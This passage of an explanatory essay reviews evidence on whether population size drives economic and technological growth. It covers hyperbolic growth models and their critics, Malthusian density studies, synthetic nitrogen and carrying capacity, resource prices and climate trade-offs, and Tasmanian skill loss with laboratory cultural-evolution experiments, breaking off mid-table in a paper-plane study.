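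Roodman does not expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread, people change their behaviour, and production depends on energy and natural resources. When he added natural resources, which production depletes, to a larger version of the model, output soared and then collapsed. He therefore reads the result as a sign of instability. An economy whose growth rate rises with its size tends to accelerate out of control or collapse, and he suspects that the steady growth of rich countries over the last two centuries is a poor guide to the long run. He thinks artificial intelligence is the most likely cause of another acceleration.

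### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth. In his preferred model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years once farming dominated. Once the transition to industry is complete, it doubles every 6.3 years.

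A new mode of growth begins as a small sector inside the old economy. Suppose a sector makes up 1 per cent of output and doubles every 15 years, while the rest hardly grows. After about a century it is as large as the rest. The growth rate of the whole economy rises gradually over that century, although each part grows at a constant rate.

Hanson reports an average error of 1.7 per cent for this version, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. His curve fits better partly because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. He thought that the world economy, then doubling about every 15 years, was partway through a slow transition to the 6.3-year pace, but by Roodman's figures it took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

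Population has a smaller part in this account because growth does not speed up within a mode, which leaves no acceleration for a growing number of inventors to explain. Hanson suggests that size may matter at the transitions between modes, either because a new mode cannot start in an economy below some minimum scale or because a larger economy has more chances to discover one.

### Garfinkel's criticism

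In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel finds very little evidence for hyperbolic growth between the beginnings of farming and the twentieth century. He says Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but thinks a single transition explains that rise at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years. He also examines archaeological series, some of which use radiocarbon-dated remains to track population, and finds that the better ones are weak evidence against hyperbolic growth.

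Kremer considered the risk that historians' theories had shaped their guesses about population. He replied that McEvedy and Jones seemed to imagine population rising after each great invention and then levelling off, a bias that would work against his model. This reasonably answers the charge of bias, but it does not make up for missing evidence.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had read a draft of Garfinkel's essay, replied beneath the published version. He accepted that figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too uncertain to show any acceleration, because an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 could account for the apparent change. But he thought this left the question open and did not favour a single jump. After 1500, where the data are good, the growth rate has risen over several centuries. In Kremer's series it was 0.23 per cent a year in 1650–1700, 0.45 per cent in 1750–1800,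 0.82 per cent in 1875–1900 and 2.0 per cent in the 1960s. Christiano also distrusted the radiocarbon evidence, because when people change how they live, they leave different remains.

The steady rise since 1650 counts against a sudden jump. It counts less against one slow transition, because a small, fast-growing sector would produce a similar gradual rise. The good data cover too short a period to show which description is right.

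Roodman, whose own estimate of the power was 0.55, objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested for a power of 1. Growth accelerates with any power above 0, so rejecting a power of 1 does not rule out acceleration. He also argued that nobody can say how badly a curve fits without first stating what kind of random error to expect. He agreed that growth may well have sped up in episodes, but pointed out that a history of sudden accelerations gives no reason to think there won't be another.

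### Correlation and cause

Korotayev and Malkov report that their very simple model accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in world population and output between AD 1 and 1973. Many models that are wrong about causes could come close to that, because two series that both rise will usually fit each other closely, whatever makes them rise. For example, a straight line accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10, even though the squares follow a curve. The period also ends just after population growth peaked, so it includes little of the slowdown that followed.

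Kremer used a harder test, comparing population with its growth rate, which would have stayed constant if population had grown exponentially. He found that the calendar year explains almost none of the variation in growth rates. A variable that grew exponentially over time could still replace population in his regression if it grew at the right speed. He doubts that any obvious economic variable grew that way. But trade, writing and the stock of known techniques all grew along with population, and nobody has good enough data to separate their effects over thousands of years.

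Population size is also the result of past population growth. Suppose better institutions made growth speed up for several centuries, and the number of inventors had no effect. Population would be largest at the end, when growth was fastest, so the regression would still show a positive slope.

The long-run series are evidence against theories in which technology, and population with it, has always grown at a constant rate. But researchers cannot use these series to identify what made growth speed up. To do that, they need cases in which populations differed in size for reasons unrelated to their technology.

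## How far technology has raised carrying capacity

Kremer's regressions compare population with its growth rate and include no measure of technology. He assumed that better technology led to more people. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this assumption by comparing countries at three dates between AD 1 and 1500. In a Malthusian regime, countries with better technology should have had more people per square kilometre but no higher incomes.

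### Early farming and population density

Ashraf and Galor used the number of years since most people in a country's present territory had taken up farming as a proxy for its technology. Early farming helped technology advance because surplus food could support people who did other work, such as scribes and craftsmen. The proxy correlates with more direct measures of technology. In AD 1000, a country with 1 per cent more years of farming scored 0.37 per cent higher on an index of communications technology and 0.38 per cent higher on one for transport, but only 0.07 per cent higher on one for pottery and metalworking. They measured land productivity by combining the share of land that is arable with an index of soil and temperature. Their population figures come from McEvedy and Jones, like most of Kremer's, and their income figures come from Maddison.

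A simple comparison of technology with population density would be hard to interpret, since dense populations may invent more. Using the date when each country began farming avoids most of this problem. Nearly all the countries were farming before AD 1, so their later populations cannot have caused them to start. But something else, such as a more skilled population, could have led to both early farming and high density later.

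Ashraf and Galor therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only by influencing the supposed cause. They counted the wild plant and animal species in each region that prehistoric people could have domesticated, used those counts to predict when farming began there, and compared population density with the predicted dates. The method works only if the wild species had no other lasting effect on population. That is plausible, because crops and livestock later spread to other regions, some of them more fertile than the places where farming began. It isn't certain, because a region rich in useful species may also have had neighbours it could learn from.

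The table gives the percentage rise in density or income for each 1 per cent increase in the number of years since farming began. All the figures allow for land productivity, latitude, access to coasts and rivers, and continent.

| Year | Density, simple comparison | Density, using wild species | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 1.93 | 3.46 | 0.11 |
| AD 1000 | 1.48 | 2.93 | 0.07 |
| 1500 | 1.09 | 2.08 | 0.16 |

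By 2000, the average country had been farming for about 4,900 years. In the simple comparison, a country that started 490 years earlier had about 11 per cent more people in 1500. The effects on population density are all statistically significant, but those on income are not. Land productivity shows the same pattern. In 1500, land that was 1 per cent more productive supported 0.58 per cent more people, who were only 0.04 per cent richer.

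The evidence on income is much weaker than the evidence on density. Ashraf and Galor had density figures for 147 countries in 1500 but income figures for only 31, too few to use the wild species as an instrument. The estimate of 0.16 has a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 0.4, so early farming may have raised incomes somewhat. Maddison's income figures could also contain a Malthusian assumption about how poor people must have been. When Ashraf and Galor gave less weight to countries with identical income figures, which might be guesses, the effects on income stayed small.

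Migration could produce the same pattern. If workers had moved to productive regions until wages were equal everywhere, those regions would have been more crowded but no richer than others. In that case, however, better technology in one region should have raised incomes in all of them. Ashraf and Galor compared improvements in technology between 1000 BC and AD 1 with changes in population density and income over the next thousand years. Density rose most where technology had improved most, while income did not rise measurably anywhere, though they had income data for only 26 countries.

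These results fit the slow population response that Bouscasse and colleagues found in England, because a head start of several centuries in farming gave population time to catch up. In 1500, countries further from the nearest of eight leading cities, among them London, Cairo, Peking and Tenochtitlan, also had lower population density, which suggests that ideas reached distant places late or not at all.

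### Synthetic nitrogen

Nitrogen fertiliser is the largest modern case. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but they cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78 per cent of the air. Farmers used to depend on manure, crop residues and legumes, whose roots house bacteria that convert nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a machine that combined nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, had a factory producing it by September 1913.

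Smil (1999) estimated that older sources of nitrogen could meet only about half of the world's need, and that almost two-fifths of the people then alive would not exist without the Haber–Bosch process. Erisman et al. (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, put the share at 44 per cent for 2000 and 48 per cent for 2008. Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* gives a more recent figure of 3.8 billion people, or half of humanity.

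Estimates of how many people synthetic nitrogen supports depend on a guess about how farming would have developed without it. Erisman et al. calculate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. They assume that other improvements, such as better seeds and machinery, would have raised productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000. On a rough version of their calculation, each hectare would then support about 2.3 people (1.9 × 1.2) without synthetic nitrogen, so the other 2.0, or 47 per cent of the 4.3, depend on it. If other improvements had raised productivity by 50 per cent, the share would be 34 per cent.

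Older methods could hardly have replaced synthetic fertiliser. According to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017), legumes in late nineteenth-century Western Europe typically yielded less than half as much as cereals. Manure only returns nitrogen that animals have eaten, and today's large herds eat crops grown with synthetic fertiliser. Smil thought, however, that rich countries could use much less fertiliser by eating less meat and producing less surplus food, but that poor, crowded countries with little land could not.

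Haber's account of his motives gives some support to Boserup, who thought that need drove invention. In his Nobel lecture he said he had mainly wanted to meet the growing demand for food, although Erisman et al. point out that he also wanted to supply Germany with explosives. The need for food explains why chemists worked on the problem, but that need had existed long before anyone could build equipment to withstand the pressures required.

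### Estimates of the maximum population

The Earth's carrying capacity is hard to state as a single number if one process can feed half of humanity. In 1679 Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, the Dutch pioneer of the microscope, estimated it at 13.4 billion people. *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?* describes Joel Cohen's later review of 66 published estimates. Leaving out one extreme figure, half of them fall between 4 and 16 billion, and those from the late twentieth century range from less than 1 billion to more than 1,000 billion. Cohen also cites a review of 94 studies with a median estimate of 7.7 billion, slightly below the present population. The estimates have spread further apart over time, whereas estimates of a constant of nature should have converged.

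Researchers often estimate carrying capacity by dividing the largest possible harvest by the least food a person needs, as Cohen (2017) explains in *How Many People Can the Earth Support?* Both numbers depend on human choices. The world was growing about 2.5 billion tonnes of cereals a year, enough to give 10 to 12 billion people adequate energy. But people ate only 43 per cent of it directly, enough for 4 to 5 billion. Another 36 per cent went to animals, and the remaining 21 per cent went mostly to industry. The number of people that the same fields can feed therefore depends greatly on how much meat people eat.

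Estimates of carrying capacity also depend on technology. Population Connection's *What Is the Carrying Capacity of Earth?* cites the biologist Edward O. Wilson's estimate that 3.5 billion acres of arable land could produce 2 billion tons of grain a year and support about 10 billion vegetarians. The harvest Cohen describes was already larger than Wilson's maximum of 2 billion tons.

Living standards and time horizons matter just as much. Cohen lists eleven questions that an estimate has to answer, including how equally people will share what they have and how long the population must last. He says there will be plenty of oil for five years but probably not for five hundred. Tucker (2020), in *We know how many people the earth can support*, takes a long enough horizon to argue that humanity exceeded the limit long ago. Cohen also suspects that some estimates are political, with high numbers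 meant to reassure people and low ones to alarm them. He doubts that the concept of carrying capacity has much scientific content.

Cohen has also proposed an equation that needs no fixed limit, which Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, restate. With K for carrying capacity and N for population, it is

change in K = c × change in N, where c = L/N

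Here L is a constant, and c is the number of people for whom each additional person makes room. When c is above 1, capacity rises faster than population and growth can accelerate. When c is below 1, growth eventually stops. If L is 4 billion, each additional person makes room for two people when the population is 2 billion, but for only half a person when it is 8 billion. The equation can describe both the long acceleration and the slowdown, but L is as hard to know as the maximum population.

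### Resource prices

Another way to look for limits is to check whether resources become scarcer as population grows. In 1980 Julian Simon, who thought that more people would find more substitutes and better methods, bet against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If their total price rose faster than inflation by 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it rose more slowly or fell, Ehrlich would pay. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

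Simon was lucky in the decade his bet covered. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60 per cent of them. Metal prices swing with wars, recessions and building booms, so ten years is too short to reveal a trend in scarcity. The result also depends on whether prices are compared with inflation or with wages, because a metal whose price keeps up with inflation still becomes more affordable if wages rise faster.

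The share of income that goes to the owners of natural resources is a better measure of how much scarcity matters. Kuruc (2026) explains in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, a report for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, that if people were close to starving for lack of farmland, they would spend nearly all their income on food, and most of that money would go to landowners. In fact, resource owners received between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent of world income over the last fifty years, and they receive less than 1 per cent in the United States today.

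This share plays the same role as s in Kremer's production function. Kuruc uses a value of 0.05, so a 1 per cent fall in world population raises income per person by about 0.05 per cent. If the formula held for large changes, halving the population would raise income per person by 3.5 per cent with Kuruc's value, 26 per cent with Kremer's one-third, and 62 per cent with the 0.7 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated for England before 1870. The benefit that Malthus would have expected from a smaller population has therefore mostly disappeared, at least for resources that have owners and prices. Kuruc does not extend the claim to populations much larger than today's, because new shortages might then appear.

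### Gains borrowed from the future

Prices are a poor measure of damage that nobody pays for. *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity* (Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette, 2012) describes fossil fuels as stored sunlight that has artificially raised carrying capacity while warming the climate and making the oceans more acidic. It also warns that soil erosion may reduce what farms can produce. In the paper's models, a population that destroys its own carrying capacity may boom and then crash.

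Some of the increase in carrying capacity from synthetic nitrogen depends on using up fossil fuels and damaging the environment. Factories make the fertiliser with natural gas or coal and release about 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to Carnegie Science. Erisman et al. report that farmers used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen in 2005, while people consumed only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen in food. Much of the rest escaped into air and water, where it feeds algal blooms and reduces the variety of wild plants. The supply is also fragile. *Low-carbon ammonia production is essential for resilient and sustainable agriculture* (Mingolla and Rosa, 2025) reports that 1.8 billion people rely on imported fertiliser or imported natural gas. The process needs hydrogen, which does not have to come from fossil fuels, so cleaner sources could reduce both its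 emissions and its dependence on gas and coal.

The ecological footprint is the best-known attempt to measure how far humanity's total demand on nature exceeds what the Earth can supply. It converts a year's use of crops, pasture, timber, fish and building land into a standard area, adds the forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide emissions, and compares the total with the productive area available. Yukalov and colleagues cited an overshoot of more than 20 per cent. The Global Footprint Network, which publishes the accounts, put demand for 2025 at about 1.8 Earths, an overshoot of about 80 per cent.

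Blomqvist and colleagues (2013) showed in *Does the Shoe Fit?* that almost all of the overshoot comes from the imaginary forest needed to absorb carbon emissions. Without carbon, humanity stays within the Earth's capacity on this measure. They also found that the method cannot detect overuse of cropland, because it calculates both demand and supply from the same harvests. A country that ruined its soil to get a bumper crop would show no cropland deficit. The figure of 1.8 Earths therefore mainly measures carbon emissions, and is little evidence of whether soils are being depleted.

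### Warming avoided and ideas lost

If most of the measured debt is carbon, a smaller population might reduce it. *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) compares that benefit with the loss of the ideas that the additional people would have produced. Kuruc, a co-author, draws on the results in his own report.

They simulated two futures. In the first, population follows the UN's main projection to 2100 and then keeps shrinking, with fertility settling at 1.66. In the second, every country with fertility below replacement immediately returns to it, and the population eventually levels off at about 13.5 billion. They chose this unrealistic jump in births to show the largest effect fertility could plausibly have. Even so, the second population is only 17 per cent larger than the first in 2100, though it is 90 per cent larger by 2200.

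The slow start explains why the climate hardly responds. Suppose emissions per person fall by a rate d each year and population grows by a rate g. All future emissions then add up to

this year's emissions / (d − g)

If emissions per person fall by 1.8 per cent a year (d) and population shrinks by 0.2 per cent a year, future emissions total 50 times this year's. If population stays constant, they total about 56 times. Past emissions are roughly another 50 times this year's, so the larger population raises the overall total by only 5 or 6 per cent. The effect is small because emissions per person will be much lower by the time the two populations differ much in size. Budolfson and colleagues note that this would not have been true half a century ago, when emissions per person had not begun to fall.

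The main estimates come from DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, with the idea equation added. The equation uses the number of workers in place of N, with λ set to 1 and β to 3.1. In the model, the world warms by 4.17°C by 2200 with the shrinking population and 4.25°C with the stable one. Technology, measured as total factor productivity, is about 3 per cent higher with the stable population in 2100 and more than 10 per cent higher in 2200.

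The gain from better technology is much larger than the loss from the additional warming. The additional 0.08°C raises climate damage by less than 4 per cent. If that damage costs a tenth of world output, the additional loss is less than 0.4 per cent of output, while better technology adds more than 10 per cent. In a much more pessimistic case, warming reaches 5.89°C with the smaller population and 6.36°C with the larger one, and the larger population still ends up richer per person. Its members are poorer for the first few decades, however, because the additional children have to grow up before they can work.

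A larger population might eventually have a cooler planet. Removing a given amount of carbon dioxide from the air costs roughly the same whatever the population, so each person pays less when there are more people. When Budolfson and colleagues assumed that the world removes more carbon than it emits from 2150, the temperature with the larger population fell to that with the smaller one after about 60 years and was lower from then on. Kuruc makes the same argument about sea walls, and adds that an ageing electorate may care less about the distant future. He calls these indirect effects speculative and notes that a smaller population can also help, since a limit on fishing leaves more fish per person when there are fewer people.

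The finding about warming is the stronger half of the comparison because it rests mostly on how slowly populations change. Budolfson and colleagues leave out the effects of more people on wildlife, water and other kinds of air pollution. They also leave out the possibility that parents and governments would spend more on each child's education if fewer children were born.

The gain in technology, by contrast, follows from the idea equation that they put into the model. They tried 192 versions with different climates, policies and damages, and some with a β of 4.5. In every one, the larger population had the higher income per person in the long run, but in every one a larger workforce or economy also speeds up technological progress. Even if the true gain were only a twentieth of the estimate, it would outweigh the additional climate damage in the main case. If the number of people had no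 effect on the rate of discovery, however, there would be no gain.

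## Isolated societies and laboratory groups

Besides tracking world population over time, Kremer compared regions separated by the sea. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the oceans and flooded land bridges. People in the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If all five regions started with similar technology and population density, those with more land had more people and, by Kremer's argument, should have advanced faster.

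### Kremer's natural experiment

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

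Technology in 1500 followed the same order as land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but without boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles. Radiocarbon dates suggest that the last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

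If population had no effect on technology and every ranking were equally likely, the chance that the four inhabited regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Kremer also tried to predict how densely people would live in each region. In his simple model, a population's growth rate is (α/s) × N, which means that 1/N falls by the same amount every year. A region with land area T and a starting density of d₀ therefore has, after t years, a density of

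1 / (1/d₀ − (α/s) × T × t)

He assumed that every region started in 10,000 BC at the world's average density, which he put at 0.0307 people per square kilometre, and chose α/s so that the Old World reached its actual density 11,500 years later. With that value, the formula correctly implies that the populations of Australia and Tasmania would hardly grow, but it predicts 2.2 million people in the Americas, which actually had at least 14 million.

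The fit to the Old World is no evidence for the model, since Kremer chose α/s to produce it. The fit is also extremely sensitive to α/s. Raising it by 1 per cent would give the Old World an infinite population before 1500, and lowering it by 1 per cent would give a density of 1.9 instead of 4.85. The value he needed is also more than six times the one he got from the growth of world population.

Kremer suggests that the population in 10,000 BC may have been larger than he assumed, and that sub-Saharan Africa had too little contact with the rest of the Old World to count as part of it. If the starting population is 10 million and sub-Saharan Africa is treated as a separate region, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2, still little more than half the actual figure. The economist David Romer pointed out to him that a λ below 1 and a negative β would fit the Americas, but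 Kremer had already ruled out a negative β based on modern evidence.

### Other differences between the regions

Large regions differ from small ones in more than population. A larger landmass has more kinds of wild plants and animals, and so more species that people could domesticate. Wheat, rice, cattle and horses came from the Old World, and maize, potatoes and llamas from the Americas, while nobody domesticated any large Australian animal. This difference could matter a lot, because Ashraf and Galor's results link domesticable species to early farming, and early farming to dense populations. An explanation based on domesticable species would rank the Old World, the Americas and Australia in the same order as Kremer's does, and three regions are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

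Land quality is less of a problem for Kremer's argument, because poor land could have slowed invention by keeping down the number of inventors, as the argument requires. More than half of mainland Australia is desert with under 30 centimetres of rain a year, which helps explain why its population density was no higher than Tasmania's.

The date of settlement cannot explain the ranking, because people reached Australia tens of thousands of years before the Americas. It also makes the Americas harder to explain with Kremer's model. If people had arrived there fairly recently, their density in 10,000 BC was probably below the world average, and the model would predict even fewer of them in 1500.

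Flinders Island is weaker evidence than the odds of 1 in 120 suggest, because small isolated groups can die out through bad luck with births, deaths or food, whatever tools they have. *Life on the edge*, a study of whether hunter-gatherers could have survived on prehistoric Malta, lists demographic instability among the risks of small islands. Kremer's example of Britain is also weak. The sea separated Britain from Europe around 5500 BC, and immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Farming and metalworking both came from the south-east, so they would have reached Britain late even if it had still been joined to Europe by land.

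### What the Tasmanians lost

Tasmania and mainland Australia make a better comparison, because neither had farming and people had walked from one to the other. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, dates their arrival in Tasmania to about 34,000 years ago and the flooding of the land bridge to 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. When Europeans came, there were about 4,000 Tasmanians, who used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 kilometres across the strait, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, multi-pronged fishing spears, sewn bark canoes and axes with ground edges.

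Some of this gap may have opened because mainland Australians invented things after the separation. That would fit Kremer's argument that small populations invent more slowly. Henrich makes the stronger claim that Tasmanians lost skills. Bone tools are his clearest evidence. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there were fifteen, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools disappeared. Tasmanians may have used some of them to sew warm clothes. Europeans found them wearing wallaby skins slung over their shoulders, with grease on their bare skin.

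Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago. One archaeologist has suggested that people there never fished and that the bones came from seals' stomachs. Henrich replies that seal bones continue to appear after the fish bones stop, but his argument does not depend on fishing.

Other archaeologists have argued that Tasmanians gave up these things for good reasons, such as a cold climate in which seals were a better food than fish. Henrich tests this idea by looking at Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is colder than Tasmania and has similar food. The Fuegians had bows, nets, fishing lines, barbed spears and paddled canoes. Making a bone-tipped arrow took them 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Climate alone therefore does not explain why Tasmanian tools were so simple. But the Fuegians were at least twice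 as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with larger groups to the north, so the comparison cannot show which of these advantages mattered.

### A model of skill loss

Henrich's explanation is that complicated skills wear away in small groups because people copy them imperfectly. Suppose that everyone in each generation tries to copy the best basket-maker of the generation before. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few, through luck or experiment, do better. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. Average skill then changes in each generation by

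−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, ln is the natural logarithm, a is the typical loss in copying and b measures how widely results vary. The number 0.577 comes from the bell-like but lopsided curve, called a Gumbel distribution, that Henrich uses to describe the learners' results. The best of N results drawn from this curve is on average b(0.577 + ln N) above the most common result.

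If a = 8 and b = 1, most people learning from a basket-maker who scores 100 will score around 92. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 people learning any one skill, since men and women did different work and children and old people added little to the number. The best of 800 learners would score on average 92 + 0.58 + 6.68, or 99.3. The next generation would start from that lower score, so the skill would decline. With 4,000 learners, the best would score 100.9 on average, and the skill would improve.

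Skill stays level when the formula equals zero, so the smallest population that avoids loss is

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

For a = 8 and b = 1, a population needs about 1,670 learners to keep a skill from declining. For an easier skill with a = 5, it needs only 83. A population of 800 could therefore forget how to make fine bone tools while its simpler stone tools improved. Tasmanian stone tools did improve slightly.

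The threshold depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured for Tasmanian crafts. It is about 620 learners when a = 7 and about 4,550 when a = 9, so a small change in a can switch the model's prediction for Tasmania between loss and progress. Copying losses differ between skills. In *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution*, volunteers passed knots along chains of people and reproduced the figure-eight knot better than the sheet bend, but the experiment gives no value for bone tools or nets.

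Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna later used the phrase "collective brain" for the broader idea that a society's technology depends on how many people learn from one another and how well connected they are, more than on any individual's intelligence. Henrich's formula gives large populations only a modest advantage. Doubling N adds 0.69 × b to each generation's gain, whether the population grows from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 1 billion to 2 billion. In Kremer's simple model, by contrast, doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology. Henrich's model is therefore a good reason to expect trouble in tiny isolated groups, but a much weaker one in a large country whose population is falling. However, the model covers only one skill at a time, and a larger population can also practise more kinds of skills.

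### Counting tools

Anthropologists have tested the idea by comparing the tools of many small societies. They count the tools and each tool's distinct working parts, or technounits. In examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one technounit, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16.

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing gear of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. The islands with small populations had simpler gear. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, was the largest society in the sample. Islands suit the question because the sea limits who can learn from whom. Earlier studies had used peoples on continents and had no data on contact between them. But ten cases is a small sample, and the anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Population Size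 Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that the data from Oceania and Tasmania do not support Henrich's model.

Mark Collard and his colleagues found different results for farmers and hunter-gatherers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, their study of 40 groups that farmed or herded, found that population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent in the number of parts. The risk of food running short had no separate effect.

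*Tool use as adaptation* describes a study by Collard and colleagues of North American hunter-gatherers from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century. Groups in riskier environments had richer tool kits, and risk predicted this richness better than population did. This is probably because people with few chances to catch food need specialised, reliable tools.

By 2016, eight studies had compared population with at least one other possible cause. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) count two that found an effect of population and six that did not. Four of the six found that only environmental risk mattered, and a fifth found that risk and how often people moved camp both mattered. Critics cited by Derex and Mesoudi (2020) in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* point out that some of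 the studies used the same data, so the tally overstates the disagreement a little.

Derex and Mesoudi also argue that risk determines how many tools people need, while population limits how many they can invent and keep. An Arctic group of 500 may need more tools than a tropical group of 5,000 and still be large enough to maintain them all. Comparing the two would then show no benefit from a larger population, although the Arctic group might lose its harpoons if it shrank to 50.

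### The dispute over copying and contact

Vaesen and colleagues also criticized the model, whose result depends on people copying the best performer. When Vaesen simulated people who copied whatever was most common, or only their own parents, population size made no difference to skill. When people copied at random, population size affected skill only within a certain range of sizes. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents.

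Henrich had partly anticipated this objection. If people copy the best performer a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, p multiplies the formula. Skill then changes more slowly, but the smallest population that avoids losing skill stays the same. Learning from parents therefore supports the critics' argument only if people never go on to learn from someone better. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) reply that people do go on to learn from others. Among the Aka, hunter-gatherers of Central Africa, people learn from their parents first and later from great hunters and respected shamans. Henrich and colleagues add that population also has an effect in other models, including some in which people copy the majority.

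The criticism of the Tasmanian evidence is harder to answer. Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only kind of object that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. A bone point is easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on to make woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which are all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming. But if the only proven loss is of something simple, it is poor evidence for a process that should destroy the most difficult skills first. The case for slow invention in Tasmania avoids this problem because it is based on the large difference between Tasmanian and mainland tools.

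Vaesen and colleagues offer another explanation for the findings on farmers and islanders. Larger societies have more specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who become skilled through practice. If so, tools get more complicated even though fewer people make each kind, which is the opposite of what Henrich's mechanism requires. This makes little difference to the broader argument about population, because Kuznets had already named specialisation as one way a larger population makes people more inventive.

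Henrich and colleagues' main reply is that the tool-count studies measure the wrong population. A census counts a group's members, while the theory concerns everyone who shares techniques, including neighbours and trading partners. Hunter-gatherers often belong to wide networks, so a band of 200 may draw on the knowledge of thousands. This is a reasonable explanation for the failed tests, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers measure contact between groups separately.

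### Experiments with small groups

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who learns from whom. Maxime Derex and colleagues published one of the best-known experiments in 2013. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that they put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a short video on how to make either an arrowhead or a fishing net, and then drew one in a computer game 15 times. Between rounds, players could see their group members' scores and study how one member had made a tool. In larger groups, tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and the group was more likely to keep making both kinds.

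Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex and Mesoudi still count the experiment as support, though Derex was its lead author.

Other experiments have used chains, in which each generation of volunteers learns from the one before and then leaves. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes experiments by Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) that compared chains of single learners with chains of five people per generation at editing an image and tying difficult knots. The chains with five people per generation were markedly better at both improving and preserving techniques. Learners could see each earlier participant's score, and in the knot experiment nearly all chose to watch only one person. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural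 accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi also found a benefit from larger groups, using jigsaw puzzles and 80 participants. In 2020, Derex and Mesoudi listed five experiments by four research teams in which larger groups did better.

By contrast, *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) found no advantage in larger groups. Participants looked at paper aeroplanes made by earlier participants, then built their own to fly as far as possible. People in larger groups had less time to look at each plane, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

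Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, removed that problem in an experiment with 543 students. Each learner had 90 seconds to study every paper plane from the previous generation, then five minutes to fold one and three throws to test it. A label beside each plane gave its longest flight. For comparison, some students worked alone and built eight planes in a row.

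| Planes studied before building | Chains | Students | Change in flight distance from first to eighth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's own last plane | 31 | 31 | +1.38 m |
| 1 | 16 | 128 | +1.21 m |
| 2 | 8 | 128 | +0.22 m |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | −0.23 m |

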